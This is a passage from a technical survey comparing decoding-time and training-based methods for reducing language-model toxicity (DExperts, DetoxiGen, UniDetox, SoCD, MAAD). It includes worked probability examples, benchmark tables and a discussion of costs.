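| | friend | fool | genius | table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Expert | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Anti-expert | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
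| Log of expert's probability divided by anti-expert's | +1.79 | −3.56 | +1.19 | −0.69 |
| Result with $\alpha = 1$ | 0.77 | 0.003 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Result with $\alpha = 2$ | 0.87 | 0.00001 | 0.13 | 0.002 |
| Result with $\alpha = 2$ and no expert | 0.87 | 0.007 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

With $\alpha = 1$, the result is the distribution that the JS version of safety training with $\beta = 1$ would reach in the theory of Haldar and colleagues. DExperts computes it one token at a time, without training the main model.

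In the last row, the main model also serves as the expert, so the scores are $(1+\alpha)s - \alpha s^-$. This requires one fewer model but is riskier with rare tokens. Suppose the vocabulary also had a meaningless token with a probability of 0.001 under the main model and one in a million under the anti-expert. Its weight would be $0.001^3 / 0.000001^2 = 1{,}000$, compared with 7.4 for the other four words together, so the model would write it more than 99% of the time. DExperts therefore keeps only the main model's most probable tokens, enough to cover 90% of the probability, before correcting their scores. In the example, this step removes "table".

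Liu and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Large with 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and $\alpha = 2$. Perspective scored the replies.

| Method | At least one toxic continuation in 25 | Perplexity | Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 52.0% | 25.45 | 0.85 |
| Further training on clean web text | 36.0% | 31.21 | 0.84 |
| Expert alone, without the main model | 46.4% | 40.61 | 0.86 |
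| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.03 | 0.83 |
| DExperts without an expert | 19.1% | 52.02 | 0.73 |
| DExperts with small experts (124M) | 11.8% | 38.20 | 0.83 |
| DExperts with large experts (774M) | 12.8% | 32.41 | 0.84 |

Most of the reduction came from the anti-expert, but adding an expert made the text more fluent and varied. The expert mattered much more for sentiment. After negative prompts, 36.4% of continuations were positive with both models and 4.4% without the expert, so moving away from negative text was not enough to produce positive text.

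The method needs little data. Three minutes of training on about 650 toxic comments reduced toxicity to about GeDi's level. The method also worked on a small GPT-3 model for which OpenAI revealed only the 100 most probable tokens at each step.

### A soft prompt instead of a second model

*Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding* (Niu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gets the undesired distribution from the main model itself. Its method, DetoxiGen, trains a soft prompt, a set of 100 vectors that the model processes before the text as if they were words. Training requires toxic comments but no harmless ones, and it adjusts only these vectors until they make the model predict toxic comments well. During generation, the model processes the text once with the soft prompt and once without it.

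DetoxiGen subtracts probabilities instead of logits:

$$\tilde{P} = P + \alpha\,(P - P^{-})$$

It then sets negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1, and rescales the result. Niu and colleagues use $\alpha = 5$. In the example, the same 90% limit has already removed "table". The word "friend" gets $0.4 + 5 \times 0.3 = 1.9$, which becomes 1. The word "fool" gets −1.7, which becomes 0, and "genius" gets 0.7. After rescaling, "friend" has a probability of 0.59 and "genius" 0.41.

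With this setting, a token is removed once the soft prompt makes it at least 1.2 times as probable. This strict rule could also remove harmless words that are common in toxic comments. However, no token's probability can grow more than sixfold before rescaling, whereas the DExperts formula has no such limit. This may be why DetoxiGen stays fluent without an expert.

GPT-2 Large with DetoxiGen generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. For 11.5% of the prompts, at least one continuation was toxic. The average maximum toxicity was 0.254, compared with 0.314 for DExperts and 0.527 for the untreated model. Perplexity was 27.54, and Dist-2 and Dist-3 were both 0.86, slightly above the untreated model's 0.85.

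The comparison with DExperts is weaker than it looks, because Niu and colleagues' figures for competing methods are identical to those in the 2021 paper, and Perspective has changed since then. On their own sample of 1,000 validation prompts, untreated GPT-2 Large gave a toxic continuation for 40.0% of prompts rather than 52.0%. The drop from about 40% to 11.5% is still large, but the 1.3-point lead over DExperts means little. Niu and colleagues did not measure relevance.

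Niu and colleagues also tried taking the undesired distribution from a model of a different size. For GPT-2 XL, the toxic share was 12.4% with its own soft prompt and 23.0% with the smallest GPT-2. For Llama-2-70B, it fell from 27.6% without treatment to 15.7% with either its own soft prompt or the 7-billion-parameter model's.

Ordinary text can take the place of a second model. In *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction*, Wingate, Shoeybi and Sorensen (2022) ran one unchanged model three times per token: on the prompt alone, on the prompt preceded by polite sentences, and on the prompt preceded by abusive ones. They then compressed the sentences into soft prompts, and even a single vector helped reduce toxicity. *DSCD* also needs no second model, because it builds the undesired distribution from the predictions of particular layers of the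 main model.

### Turning the contrast into training data

*UniDetox* uses the contrast only once, to write training text. GPT-2 XL generates the text, favouring tokens to which it assigns a higher probability than a copy of itself trained on hate speech does. Other models then train on this text in the ordinary way. This works because, to a first-order approximation, the contrast tends to select text that moves a model's parameters in the opposite direction from training on hate speech.

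SoCD, which Shao and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, is their method for rewriting offensive text with a toxic model's guidance. They argue that standard contrastive decoding suppresses too many useful tokens for this task. In SoCD, the divergence $\delta$ between the two models' predictions sets the strength of the correction:

$$\alpha = \frac{\ln(1+\delta)}{1+\ln(1+\delta)}$$

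This gives 0.09 for a divergence of 0.1 and 0.41 for a divergence of 1. The algorithm selects that share of the vocabulary, up to half, and lowers each selected token's logit by $\alpha$ times the absolute value of its logit in the toxic model. It chooses the final rewrite from 18 versions of each text, three at each of six sampling temperatures.

Shao and colleagues say they aim to clean pretraining data, but they only fine-tuned already pretrained models on 640 rewritten texts. Their results therefore show that the rewritten text is useful for fine-tuning, but not that a model pretrained on a cleaned corpus would be less toxic.

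The method also worked on newer models. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation among 25 fell from 39% to 20% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 55% to 20% for Llama-3.1-8B. For both models, accuracy on MMLU fell by about three points and Dist-2 fell from about 0.4 to 0.25.

How much the softer correction helps is unclear. For Llama 2, the toxic share was 25% after training on text rewritten with the instruction alone, 15% with standard contrastive decoding, and 16% to 20% with SoCD, depending on the divergence. Standard contrastive decoding also gave the lowest perplexity of these methods. SoCD did better for Falcon-7B, with a toxic share of 13% to 19%, compared with 18% for the instruction alone and 20% for standard contrastive decoding.

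Some of the printed rewrites are poor. One turned an angry complaint about foreigners into a statement that foreigners don't bother the speaker. Another removed a slur but kept the antisemitic claim, as "the Jews have taken control". A toxicity classifier could miss that claim, and a model trained on the text could learn it. After training, the share of GPT-2 XL's replies with ten tokens or fewer, including empty ones, also rose from 4.6% to 9.1%.

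### A small model that corrects replies

*From Chaos to Cure*, by Shang, Cheng and colleagues (AAAI 2026), presents MAAD, a method that needs only the main model's text, whereas DExperts and DetoxiGen need its token probabilities. MAAD gives the prompt and the main model's reply to the Detoxifier, a Llama model with one billion parameters, which writes a corrected version of both rather than subtracting a toxic distribution.

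Its training data come from a process of locating and editing:

1. A classifier finds the runs of one to three tokens that contribute most to a prompt's toxicity.
2. A chatbot replaces them. The new prompt must have a toxicity score of at most 0.2 and a similarity to the original of at least 0.8.
3. The main model continues the cleaned prompt, which gives the corrected reply.
4. The Detoxifier learns to turn the original prompt and reply into the corrected ones. In a warm-up phase on 20% of the data, it only copies its input, so that it learns to leave good replies alone.

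During generation, the Detoxifier keeps only tokens that are at least a tenth as probable as the most probable one. In the four-word example the threshold is 0.04, so all the words remain, even "table". If "friend" had a probability above 0.91, no other word could reach the threshold. The rule is meant to allow variety where the model is uncertain and prevent mistakes where it is confident. Standard contrastive decoding limits its candidates with the same rule, although Shang and colleagues present it as new.

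The table gives results for GPT-2 XL on 10,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Similarity compares the embeddings of the prompt and the continuation.

| Method | At least one toxic continuation in 25 | Similarity | Perplexity | Dist-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 58.4% | 0.506 | 32.6 | 0.857 |
| Further training on clean text | 25.4% | 0.435 | 40.3 | 0.864 |
| *DisCup* | 25.4% | 0.426 | 55.8 | 0.847 |
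| *UniDetox* | 21.2% | 0.512 | 31.8 | 0.847 |
| GeDi | 26.7% | 0.402 | 73.5 | 0.848 |
| DExperts | 25.7% | 0.418 | 59.1 | 0.833 |
| MAAD | 7.1% | 0.531 | 26.2 | 0.866 |
| MAAD without the cut-off | 7.5% | 0.492 | 29.1 | 0.848 |

The cut-off had almost no effect on toxicity but improved the other three measures. On the 5,000 most toxic prompts, MAAD reduced the toxic share from 92.1% to 24.3%, compared with 52.5% for DExperts. The same Detoxifier, trained once on data from GPT-2 XL, also reduced the toxic share to below 7% for Llama-2-7B, OPT-6.7B and Mistral-7B on the random prompts.

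MAAD scored better than the untreated model on similarity and perplexity, which is surprising for a correction. Shang and colleagues calculated perplexity on the prompt and continuation together. If they used the cleaned prompt, some of the improvement comes from the prompt rather than the continuation. Cleaning the prompt also changes what the user said, so someone who quotes an insult to ask for advice about it might get a reply to a milder remark.

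### Costs

Training methods add no time or memory when a model generates text, but developers have to repeat them for every model. In Liu and colleagues' timings, GPT-2 Large took 0.094 seconds to write a 20-token continuation, with or without further training on clean text. DExperts took 0.186 seconds with small experts and 0.334 with large ones. Large experts also triple the memory needed for parameters, while small ones add about a third. Training a pair of experts took about 16 hours for the large size and 3 hours for the small.

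DetoxiGen needs almost no extra memory for parameters. Its soft prompt for GPT-2 Large has 128,000 numbers, less than 0.02% of the model's size. But the model still has to run twice for every token, so for a very large model such as Llama-2-70B, using a small separate model may take less computation. In a timing test, MAAD took 3.1 seconds and DExperts took 5.3. However, MAAD's Detoxifier cannot start until the main model has finished its reply, so users cannot read the text as the main model writes it.

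UniDetox and SoCD require generating text once, then briefly fine-tuning each model on it. Generating 18 versions of every document in a pretraining corpus would still take a great deal of computation. Text from GPT-2 XL worked on three larger models with the same settings. DExperts is harder to transfer because the additional models must share the main model's vocabulary and the right strength varies between models. In the UniDetox experiments, a strength of 1.8 raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity to 69.27, but OPT-6.7B's only to 25.92.

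Developers can change the strength of a correction applied during generation for each use, or switch it off, without retraining. Anyone who has the main model's weights can do the same, and Niu and colleagues point out that reversing the correction's sign makes the model favour the undesired style. The effects of training are harder to undo but not permanent, since amplifying seven neurons restored GPT-2's toxicity after DPO.

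### Direct comparisons of fluency and relevance

Shao and colleagues compared DExperts with the two methods that turn the contrast into training data. Each cell lists the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, followed by perplexity and Dist-2.

| Model | Untreated | DExperts | *UniDetox* | SoCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 54%, 17.5, 0.43 | 48%, 18.1, 0.44 | 42%, 11.3, 0.33 | 18%, 21.5, 0.22 |
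| Llama-2-7B | 59%, 7.5, 0.41 | 45%, 10.6, 0.40 | 28%, 7.0, 0.22 | 16%, 18.4, 0.21 |
| OPT-6.7B | 79%, 16.7, 0.42 | 60%, 26.7, 0.38 | 26%, 10.9, 0.30 | 16%, 22.9, 0.25 |
| Falcon-7B | 59%, 10.7, 0.43 | 29%, 28.2, 0.39 | 31%, 10.7, 0.23 | 13%, 25.0, 0.21 |

Training on contrastive text usually removed more toxicity, but it made the replies much more alike. UniDetox's low perplexity partly reflects this sameness. DExperts kept nearly all the variety.

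DExperts can probably do better than the table shows. The UniDetox paper tested the version without an expert and limited its strength so that perplexity stayed close to UniDetox's. Shao and colleagues report nearly the same figures for GPT-2 XL, so they seem to have used that version too.

There is less evidence on relevance, and it doesn't clearly favour either approach. In MAAD's comparison, DExperts scored 0.418 for similarity to the prompt, close to two training methods (0.426 and 0.435) but below UniDetox (0.512). Annotators comparing Click with DExperts saw almost no difference in relevance. When Liu and colleagues had people compare positive continuations of negative prompts, the raters found DExperts more relevant and more fluent than a model trained further on positive text.

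How a model samples can matter more than any of these differences. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) retested GPT-2 Large on 1,199 difficult prompts, using current Perspective scores and a nearly deterministic temperature of 0.1. With three continuations per prompt, DExperts reduced the toxic share only from 63.9% to 56.2% and left perplexity almost unchanged. GeDi reduced it to 25.0%, but perplexity rose from 4.13 to 7.46.

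The limit on candidates may explain why DExperts had so little effect. If "fool" had a probability of 0.4 and "friend" 0.3, a temperature of 0.1 would raise "fool" to 0.95. If the algorithm applies the 90% limit after the temperature, "fool" would be the only candidate left, and no correction could remove it.
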